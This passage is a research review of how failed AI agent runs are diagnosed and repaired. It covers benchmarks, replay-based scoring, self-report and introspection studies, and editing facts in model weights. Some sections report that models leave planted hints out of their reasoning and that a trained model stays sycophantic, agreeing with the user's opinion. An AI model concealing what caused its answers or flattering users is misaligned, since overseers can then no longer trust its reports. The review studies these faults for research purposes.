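Who&When is a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, with the mistaken step in each run labeled. The methods in its original study identified that step 25.5% of the time on one part of the data and 8.8% on the other. These results suggest that the task is hard, though a method can sometimes score well without analyzing the run correctly.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In three groups of failed runs, always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

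It does so well because of how the runs were labeled. In most of these failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. No single action had ruined the run, but every run needed a label, so Naagarajan and Streif marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

They also looked for steps that had decided the outcome. After each change the agent made to the database, a program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first change that makes this impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step, and on failures of this kind the last-step rule did little better than chance.

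A model can also score badly on the labels without misreading the run. In the group where the last-step rule scored 88%, a judge with 24 billion parameters scored 41%. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, it scored 85%, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

Canale and Soulis describe the 67–96% range as a result for existing benchmarks, but it covers only those three groups of runs, all from Naagarajan and Streif's own dataset. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule based on position scores 12% and 16%, and on a set of failed coding runs it scores 5%. A more widespread problem with labels is that a run may contain several errors, and a benchmark that accepts only one step will then count other reasonable answers as wrong. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, 81.1% of 143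 runs had more than one marked error.

### How ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis

The agents in ReplayRCA work in the simulated back office of an online shop. Their tasks contain traps like those in the returns example, such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one. In one kind of task, the agent must calculate a customer's compensation for late deliveries, allowing for earlier refunds, a yearly cap and a memo that changes the promised dates. At the end, a program checks whether the shop's records match the correct result to the cent.

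The test of a diagnosis has five steps:

1. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the task and the whole run. It learns that the run failed but not why.
2. The diagnoser names one step and one action to replace the agent's action there.
3. A program restores the office to its state before that step by repeating all the earlier actions, and checks that every result matches the original.
4. The program carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone to the end. This happens five times.
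5. As a control, the program restores the same state, carries out the agent's own action again, and lets the agent continue. This also happens five times.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the agent's own action

If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the replacement and in none of five after its own action, the score is +80 points. A replacement that makes success less likely gets a negative score. The diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent, because the program deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

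The control is necessary because an agent that restarts from the middle of a run may succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reruns vary, using 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Even with the model at its least random setting, rerunning the whole task without guidance reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. Three methods that restarted the task repaired at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. Keeping the earlier steps fixed and intervening once at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%.

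In ReplayRCA, repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. The diagnosers usually chose steps from which the agent rarely recovered on its own, so subtracting the success rate of this control at those steps lowered their scores by only 2 to 12 points, but it still changed their ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked fourth by success rate after its replacements, at 53.2%, but ninth after Canale and Soulis subtracted the control.

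### One failed run and thirteen diagnoses

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Thirteen models diagnosed the failure.

| Diagnosers | Step | Replacement | After the replacement | After the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
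| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly identified a refund as the error, although the checker had accepted it, and its replacement for the refund made every continuation fail. If the program had kept the refund, the agent would have gone on to write a new email, which it got right in three cases out of five, so the wrong diagnosis led to much worse results than no diagnosis.

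The table also shows why the control has to start from the same step as the replacement. The agent's chance of recovering on its own was 60% from step 42 but only 20% from step 43, where the program resends the faulty email before the agent continues.

### Results on 62 failures

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were likely to happen again. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and it could succeed at most once in five when the program repeated its own action before the first irreversible step. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

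The last column of the next table gives the share of failures for which a model chose the same step as most of the other models. Canale and Soulis used this agreement as a substitute for a label.

| Diagnoser | Success after the replacement | Causal repair | Chose the most common step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | +48.4 | 74% |
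| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.5% | +47.1 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | 49.0% | +45.2 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.8% | +38.4 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | +37.1 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 68% |

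The best score, +51.3, has a 95% interval from +40 to +63. All thirteen models did far better than the control, so their diagnoses contained useful information about the failures. But the scores give little basis for ranking the models. There are 78 pairs of models, and at the usual significance threshold, about four would appear to differ by chance. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, no pair differed significantly.

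Five of the failures were never repaired by any model in any continuation. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, and one action can't fix them all. The average score was +73.5 for the 12 runs that lacked both a refund and a complete email, and +13.4 for the 13 runs with three or more kinds of fault.

GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most often about where a run went wrong, but came eighth at repairing runs. Canale and Soulis conclude that these are different abilities. That is plausible, but the figures are too noisy to settle it. The correlation between the models' rankings on agreement and on causal repair is 0.43. This is close to the average correlation of 0.47 that Canale and Soulis found between two causal repair rankings, each based on a random half of the failures.

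They also tested the last-step shortcut by making GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step of every run, while letting it choose the action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. The score stayed well above zero because some runs had failed for lack of one final action. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded. A rule that picked the last step without reading the run would score zero, because it would have no replacement action to offer.

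### Effective repairs and earlier causes

A high score shows that changing one action at one step would have saved the run, but that step may not be where the error began. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 may repair the run. Both diagnoses pass the counterfactual test, and the benchmark accepts both.

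Only the first explains the mistake. The second could succeed because a capable diagnoser did the difficult part of the agent's job. The control repeats the agent's own action, so it doesn't rule this out. A stricter control would give the agent an equally helpful action at some other step. Canale and Soulis report that replacements that only made the agent read something it had skipped scored +41.1 on average, while those that redid the faulty operation scored +46.5. The two groups cover different failures, but much of the benefit seems not to have depended on the diagnoser doing the agent's work.

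Canale and Soulis measured only whether a diagnosis can help repair one run. Neither kind of replacement changes the agent, so a developer would still have to use the diagnosis to write a better instruction or train the agent further.

The diagnosers mostly judged other models' failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wasn't among the thirteen diagnosers, produced 41 of the 62 failed runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 produced 11 and GPT-6 Luna 10, and both were also diagnosers, so they judged some of their own failures. All three are small models and ran without extended reasoning when acting as agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and those runs usually recovered when replayed. Nobody knows yet whether strong agents' failures are harder to repair.

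The comparison between diagnosers was also uneven. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they used up the allowed output before answering. With a larger allowance, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, a gain larger than most of the gaps in the table. All the runs come from one simulated office, where nearly every lasting failure involved late deliveries or product recalls.

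### Preventing a failure during the run

In a second test, the model watches the run as it happens, without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action, it can let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it can make only one replacement per run. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing finished runs but only +30.6 when supervising live ones. It was the only model whose two scores differed significantly. A model that explains failures well may therefore be less good at preventing them, though the evidence comes from one model. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and in 81% of the failing runs it made the agent read something, which left the later decision to the agent. One of the two best supervisors was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model that was mostly supervising its own failures, although it reasoned at length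 when supervising and did not when acting as the agent.

### Matching the repair to the error

ReplayRCA leaves the choice of repair to the diagnoser. Other methods sort failures into types and give each type its own repair. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its diagnosis model takes a failed run and outputs the type of error and the first step affected by it.

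| Error | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer was right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning | The agent found enough evidence and misused it | Reason again from the first faulty step, with the same documents |
| Retriever | A sensible query returned the wrong documents | Reword the query and fetch more documents |
| Search | The query rested on an earlier mistake | Plan the search again from that point |

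In the last three cases, the agent keeps the steps before the error. In most of the tests, this makes the repair two to three times as fast as starting again.

Jiao and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to label failed runs and explain its reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce the labels and explanations. Each of these diagnosis models has the same base model as the agent whose failures it reads, so the method is close to self-diagnosis, but with extra training from the stronger model.

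The next table shows the percentage of failed runs that each method repaired for three kinds of search agent based on Qwen3-8B. RAG-Critic is an earlier method that diagnoses a broad type of error and then replans the whole run.

| Agent | Start again | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 9.9% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 12.2% | 19.8% |

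Doctor-RAG did better than the control, starting again, in every case, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, its diagnosis model is given the correct answer, even in the final tests, so a "format" diagnosis also reveals that the agent's answer was essentially right. Second, the model repairs a format error by writing at least ten versions of the answer, and the repair counts if any of them matches the correct one. Without format errors, the overall repair rate would fall from about 20% to about 17%. Because the method needs the correct answer, it also works only on questions that someone has already answered.

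Jiao and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three question sets, the full method raised accuracy on the failed runs by 11.4 points. The gain was 6.3 points when every type of error got the same general repair, and 8.6 points when the repair matched the type of error but was made without the error's location.

A second test gives a smaller estimate. The diagnosis model's labels matched those of Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger model, on 81.3% of 3,131 failures. Doctor-RAG repaired 22.1% of the failures where the labels matched and 10.5% of the others, but the others may have been harder. Jiao and colleagues therefore reran the repairs on the 587 mismatched cases, using the stronger model's labels. The repair rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%, partly because most of the mismatches were between retriever and search errors, which get similar repairs.

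The starting repair rate here is 17.2%, but the same 587 cases had a rate of 10.5% in the first comparison. Jiao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than the benefit of the better labels. A model also produced all these labels, and no replay tested whether the step labeled as the cause had led to the failure.

### One diagnosis for a whole kind of task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, diagnose what goes wrong in a kind of task instead of in a single run. They argue that programming agents recover well because a compiler error or failed test shows them what kind of mistake they made, whereas most other agents learn only that they failed. Adding every kind of help to the prompt can then do harm. For example, a long manual doesn't help an agent that keeps attempting impossible actions.

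The DARC method starts by running the agent on practice tasks and measuring visible signs of failure, such as impossible actions or badly formatted answers. It uses these measurements, not the agent's account of itself, to identify the most important type of failure and decide which repairs stay available. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agents often attempted actions that the situation didn't allow, so DARC keeps only repairs that restrict actions. In AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, it keeps repairs that supply missing procedures. For extracting financial data in a strict format, it keeps worked examples and adjusts how many the agent sees.

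DARC then tries the remaining repairs on training tasks and looks for the best order in which to use them:

value of a sequence = success rate − λ · max(0, average cost − free allowance)

λ sets how heavily the number of steps counts against a sequence of repairs. Suppose repair A takes 10 steps and solves 50 of 100 tasks, repair B takes 30 steps and solves 60, and together they solve 70. If the agent tries A first and B only when A fails, it takes 10 + 0.5 · 30 = 25 steps on average. In the opposite order it takes 30 + 0.4 · 10 = 34. Both orders solve 70 tasks, so with λ = 0.01 and a penalty only on average steps above 20, the first scores 0.70 − 0.01 · 5 = 0.65 and the second 0.70 − 0.01 · 14 = 0.56. DARC chooses the sequence with the highest score and doesn't change it afterwards.

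Wang and colleagues report better average results than the unaided agent and than general collections of advice, with fewer steps or fewer examples. Searching all the repairs for the best sequence, without first removing those that don't match the diagnosis, tests the diagnosis more directly. On ALFWorld, this search reached the same accuracy, so the diagnosis wasn't necessary for finding a good sequence there, though it made finding one easier.

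Using one diagnosis for a whole kind of task will also be wrong for some runs. A household agent that fails because it has forgotten the goal gets the same restriction on its actions as one that fails because it tries to open a table. And DARC moves to the next repair only when a checker reports that the last one failed, but few agents outside a benchmark have a reliable checker.

### Keeping several explanations open

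A failed run often fits more than one explanation. *RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of competing explanations and revises it after each attempted repair. Each repair edits a file of written skills that the agent reads before it acts, and the agent's weights stay fixed. The same model performs the task, proposes the explanations and writes the repairs.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. Instead, it cooled an egg and repeatedly examined the mug without picking it up. The model proposed two explanations, that the agent had chosen the wrong object and that it had left out the step of picking up the mug. Explanations start with equal weight, here 0.5 each.

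The model then writes several possible changes to the skill file, called patches, and marks which explanations each one addresses. RESKILL gives each patch a score:

score of a patch = sum of the weights of the explanations it addresses

A patch that addressed only one of the two explanations would score 0.5. RESKILL chose a patch that told the agent to pick up the mug before cooling it, which addressed both and scored 1. The agent retried the task with the new instruction and succeeded.

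If the second attempt fails, the model studies the new run and draws up a new list of explanations. Those that appear again keep their weights, and new ones share an amount equal to the failed patch's score. RESKILL then scales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there were two explanations, each weighted 0.5, and the failed patch addressed only the first. If both appear again and the model adds a third, all three end at one third. The first explanation loses no more weight than the second, so the failed attempt counts against it only if the model drops it from the list. This caution makes some sense, since a patch can fail because of poor wording even when its diagnosis is right.

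Deng and colleagues compared RESKILL with two simpler methods. Direct repair writes one patch from the failed run. Hypothesis repair first lists possible explanations for the failure and then writes one patch. Each method had up to seven repair attempts in ALFWorld and four in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

| Task and model | Before repair | Direct repair | Hypothesis repair | RESKILL |
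|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 21.1 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-4B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

RESKILL did best in all six cases, beating direct repair by an average of 3.7 points and hypothesis repair by 3.3. More than half of its total lead over direct repair comes from one case, Qwen2.5-3B in TextCraft. In ALFWorld, which has 274 tasks, RESKILL solved four to seven more than direct repair.

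Hypothesis repair, which asks the model to explain the failure before writing a patch, beat direct repair by only 0.4 points on average and did worse in all three ALFWorld cases. RESKILL's advantage must come from how it uses the explanations or from having several patches to choose from, since the other two methods wrote only one per attempt. Choosing at random from the same patches would help to separate these two possible causes.

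Most of the improvement over the starting scores can't be credited to the diagnoses either without a control like ReplayRCA's, such as retrying the agent with an irrelevant instruction. The success rates also count only whether the agent eventually solved the task it had failed. They don't measure whether a new instruction, which stays in the skill file, helps or harms the agent on other tasks.

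## Training a model to report what caused its answer

In RESKILL, the model that failed a task also proposes the explanations for its failure. But a model can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose an employee asks the shop's chatbot why it told the customer she had 30 days, and it replies, "Because the shop's returns policy allows 30 days." This explanation sounds right whatever produced the figure, so it doesn't help the employee choose a repair.

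A true report names something that affected the answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, add a second requirement called grounding, meaning that the report has to arise from the process it describes. A chatbot that always blamed its documents would be right only by luck when they were at fault, and it would still blame them after someone had corrected them. People also give ungrounded reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes.

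To check a model's report, researchers need to know the real cause. They can create one by fine-tuning a known preference into the model. They can also change part of the input, or some of the activations, and measure whether the output changes. The results of this counterfactual test can serve as training examples.

### Reporting an implanted preference

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, implanted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented the tastes of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

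score = sum over the attributes of weight · value

The values run from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so Macbeth chooses the second flat.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random.

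The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Learning the preferences had therefore also taught the models something about how they made their choices.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the characters' weights. Each training example paired a question about one character's weights with the correct answer. The researchers trained the models on half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of choices, to see whether the skill carried over to preferences that nobody had implanted.

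| Weights to report | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, for characters left out of the report training | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| The model's own, for new characters | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The second row is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first. A model probably uses common sense to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and it can use the same common sense to guess the weights. Training might also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently. A control could keep the format of the training examples but shuffle the weights between characters. Plunkett and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may have disposed the models to report certain weights without any "looking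 inward". They tested only choices between options with listed attributes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill extends to other kinds of decision.

### Predicting the effect of a hint

In one task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer by removing the hint. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then ran the model again without it. If the answer changed from A to C, the hint had caused the A. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict, from the question with the hint, whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

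In a second task, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output will change and, if so, what it will become.

The table shows how often the whole prediction was right. All the predictions are about Qwen3-8B, and the two trained models learned from the same kind of data.

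| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed in about half. The untrained model's very low score makes the gain from training look larger than it was, because a prediction had to get both parts right. On the simpler question of whether the answer would change, training raised the score from 44.4 to 87.0 on a scale of 0 to 100 that balances the two kinds of error.

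In a third task, Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe the kind of text that produces a given pattern in its activations, with descriptions such as "city names". It did well on new patterns of the same type. On its complete activations, its advantage over an untrained method was smaller, with a score of 49.7 against 43.3. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, so their results don't show that learning to explain one kind of cause helps with another.

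### When the model's behaviour changes

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, and its explanations may then describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this and got what is probably the strongest result of 2026 in this area. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while limiting how far that behaviour could move:

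loss = average of −log π(explanation | question) + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model being trained, and the KL divergence measures how much their ordinary answers differ. λ sets the strength of the limit.

Training still changed some of the model's behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B in both cases. The explanation supported by the training data, that removing the hint would change the answer, is now false. On questions where the correct explanation differed between the original and trained models, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging personal disputes, where the model might favour whoever told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. With λ set to zero, the explanations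 fitted the old behaviour better.

The model can't have copied these explanations from its training data, which contained the outdated ones. Guo and colleagues went further and taught a model to answer nonsense questions without showing it any explanations for them. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model that had not been trained on the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

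The explanations can also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than it explained Llama's, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

A model could do all this without examining the cause of its answer. To predict what it would answer without the hint, it can work through the question as if the hint were absent and compare the two answers. This is a valid counterfactual test inside the model, but it works only if the model knows which part of the prompt to ignore. Guo and colleagues give it that information in their questions.

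### Causes that models leave out

Outside these experiments, nobody tells the model which influence to consider. Readers often treat a model's reasoning trace as an account of what caused its answer. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models in earlier studies used hints planted in the prompt and acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a more recent figure for gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and identified the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer. A second model read the reasoning and tried to predict what gpt-oss-120b would answer if the cue were removed. On a set of logic problems, the second model identified only 12% of the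 cases in which the cue had changed the answer.

Other models may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but that study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

Hase and Potts then trained the model to report the influence of a cue. When its reasoning misled the second model, they had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the reasoning to mention the cue, and trained the first model to prefer the rewritten version. The second model then identified 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Asking for more reasoning effort had not helped consistently.

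In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model reasons that eating it was a minor matter and answers "no". After training, it reasons that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but that it will adjust its response to the user's opinion. It still answers "no". As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the sycophancy visible without reducing it.

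The improvement extended to new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly to cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts instead trained the model on varied changes to the question, the second model's predictions improved by only about two percentage points. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to report one influence will report another.

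### Accurate reports with the wrong source

A model's report can be accurate in every ordinary test and still not depend on the thing it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* with reports about single neurons, the small units inside a model whose activations are individual numbers. They trained models to read a text and report how active a particular neuron was at a particular word.

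Ordinary fine-tuning produced accurate reports of the neuron's activation. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the activation with another value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in the later layers. The models had learned to predict the activation from other signals that usually went with it. Similarly, someone who estimated a room's temperature from the date would be right most days, but would miss the change when somebody turned on the heating.

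Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also replacing the activation during training and rewarding reports of the replacement value. The reports then followed the neuron's activation much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers the model hadn't trained on.

The same problem could affect reports of implanted preferences. Atkinson and colleagues looked for it by repeating Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on open models, whose weights they could examine. They trained Qwen3-32B only to make the characters' choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences it was using. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate.

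The preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers as the reports improved, perhaps because the parts of the model that put things into words could then use them. To test whether choices and reports shared a source, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but one reported more accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

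This is good evidence that the accurate reports were at least partly grounded. But the ranges for the two groups overlap, so the measure can't show that a particular model's reports are grounded, and a developer who doubts one report would still have to test it.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

A model with privileged access, meaning access to information about itself that outsiders lack, should explain its behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. Results from Li and colleagues support the idea that models have such access. Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from its own prompts about 25 percentage points more often than Llama did. Llama-3.1-8B described its own activation patterns better than Qwen did, scoring 76.2 out of 100 against 70.3, so Qwen wasn't simply the better explainer. Llama-3.1-8B also slightly outscored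 a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which scored 74.1.

But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the same task, so the advantage isn't exclusive to the model itself. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations resembled the target's. Some of the advantage may therefore come from already knowing the format of the activations, which other models first have to learn to translate. That can't explain the result with hints, where the explainer sees only text. Qwen may do better there because it can answer the question itself without the hint, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would answer.

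*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage in models without special training. The paper compared a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers could do as well from the input alone. When they chose labels that couldn't be inferred from the text's meaning, the model they tested did little better than always giving the most common label.

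In a test of claims that models notice when someone alters their activations, four open models often reported an alteration when only the prompt had steered them towards a topic. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify what it was. Knowing only that something unusual happened isn't enough to work out what to repair.

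These objections mostly concern models that weren't trained to explain themselves, so they don't overturn the results of Li and colleagues. Singh and colleagues also require evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such, which is more than causal correction needs. A developer needs only a correct diagnosis. If a second model can supply one, privileged access is unnecessary, and if the first model is 25 points more accurate, it is worth asking the first model, whatever explains its advantage.

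### From a report to a repair

Most of these experiments give the model a possible cause to assess. Plunkett and colleagues list the five attributes, Li and colleagues point to the hint, and Tang and colleagues specify the neuron. In the returns example, this would be like asking whether the old document caused the answer, when the hard part was suspecting the document. Hase and Potts come closer to a real diagnosis because their model mentions the cue without being asked about it, but it had trained on similar cues.

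A developer who suspects that a hint or a document caused an answer can also test this easily without a trained report, by removing the suspected cause and running the model again. Li and colleagues obtained their training examples this way. Self-reports would be more valuable where this test takes a lot of compute, as with training data, or where the model can point out a cause that nobody had considered. The experiments with hints and neurons provide little evidence about either case.

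None of these experiments uses a trained report to choose a repair. Tang and colleagues mention self-correction as a future use. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to behave as its explanations describe. An explanation that is wrong about what the model does may still describe what it should do, so this training could improve the behaviour, but it would not identify the actual cause. DEBUGLM comes closest because a developer can block the dataset that its model reports, though that dataset may not have caused the answer.

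To test this training directly, researchers could plant the causes of a set of faults. The trained model, the same model without the training, and a second model would each name a cause without choosing from a list. The researchers would then make the repair that each diagnosis implied and see whether it worked. ReplayRCA already scores diagnoses by whether the repair succeeds, but it doesn't train models to explain their own failures.

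## Finding and repairing a fault in the weights

If the shop's chatbot learned the 30-day return period from old web pages, it must store that figure somehow in its weights. A developer who could find the right weights might edit them to change the 30 to 14, without retraining the model or adding to the prompt. Researchers first tried this repair on simple facts and learned that where a model recalls a fact can be a poor guide to where best to change it.

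### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle. They ran the model on each sentence in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers store its activations.
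2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the clean activations at one layer and one token.

The importance of the restored activations is then

effect = P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect came mainly from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and much less from attention, which moves information between tokens.

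Meng and colleagues then edited an MLP in the middle layers with a method they call ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory. The input k represents the subject, and the output W · k contains what the model recalls about it. The researchers search for an output v that would make the model give a new answer, and then change W so that k produces v. If k has length 1, and leaving out an adjustment for which inputs are common in ordinary text, the edit is

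W_new = W + (v − W · k) · kᵀ

For any other input q, the output changes by (v − W · k) times (k · q). A subject whose input is at right angles to k keeps its old output, and one with k · q = 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. So the edit can change one fact and leave most others alone.

They tested ROME by editing false facts into the model, which it was unlikely to have learned already. The first two columns of the table show how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, for the original sentence and for rewordings of it. The third shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

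| Method | Original sentence | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers. It carried over to reworded prompts best when made in the middle layers, where restoring activations had also had the largest effect. They took this as evidence that the model stores its facts in those layers.

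### The best place to edit may be elsewhere

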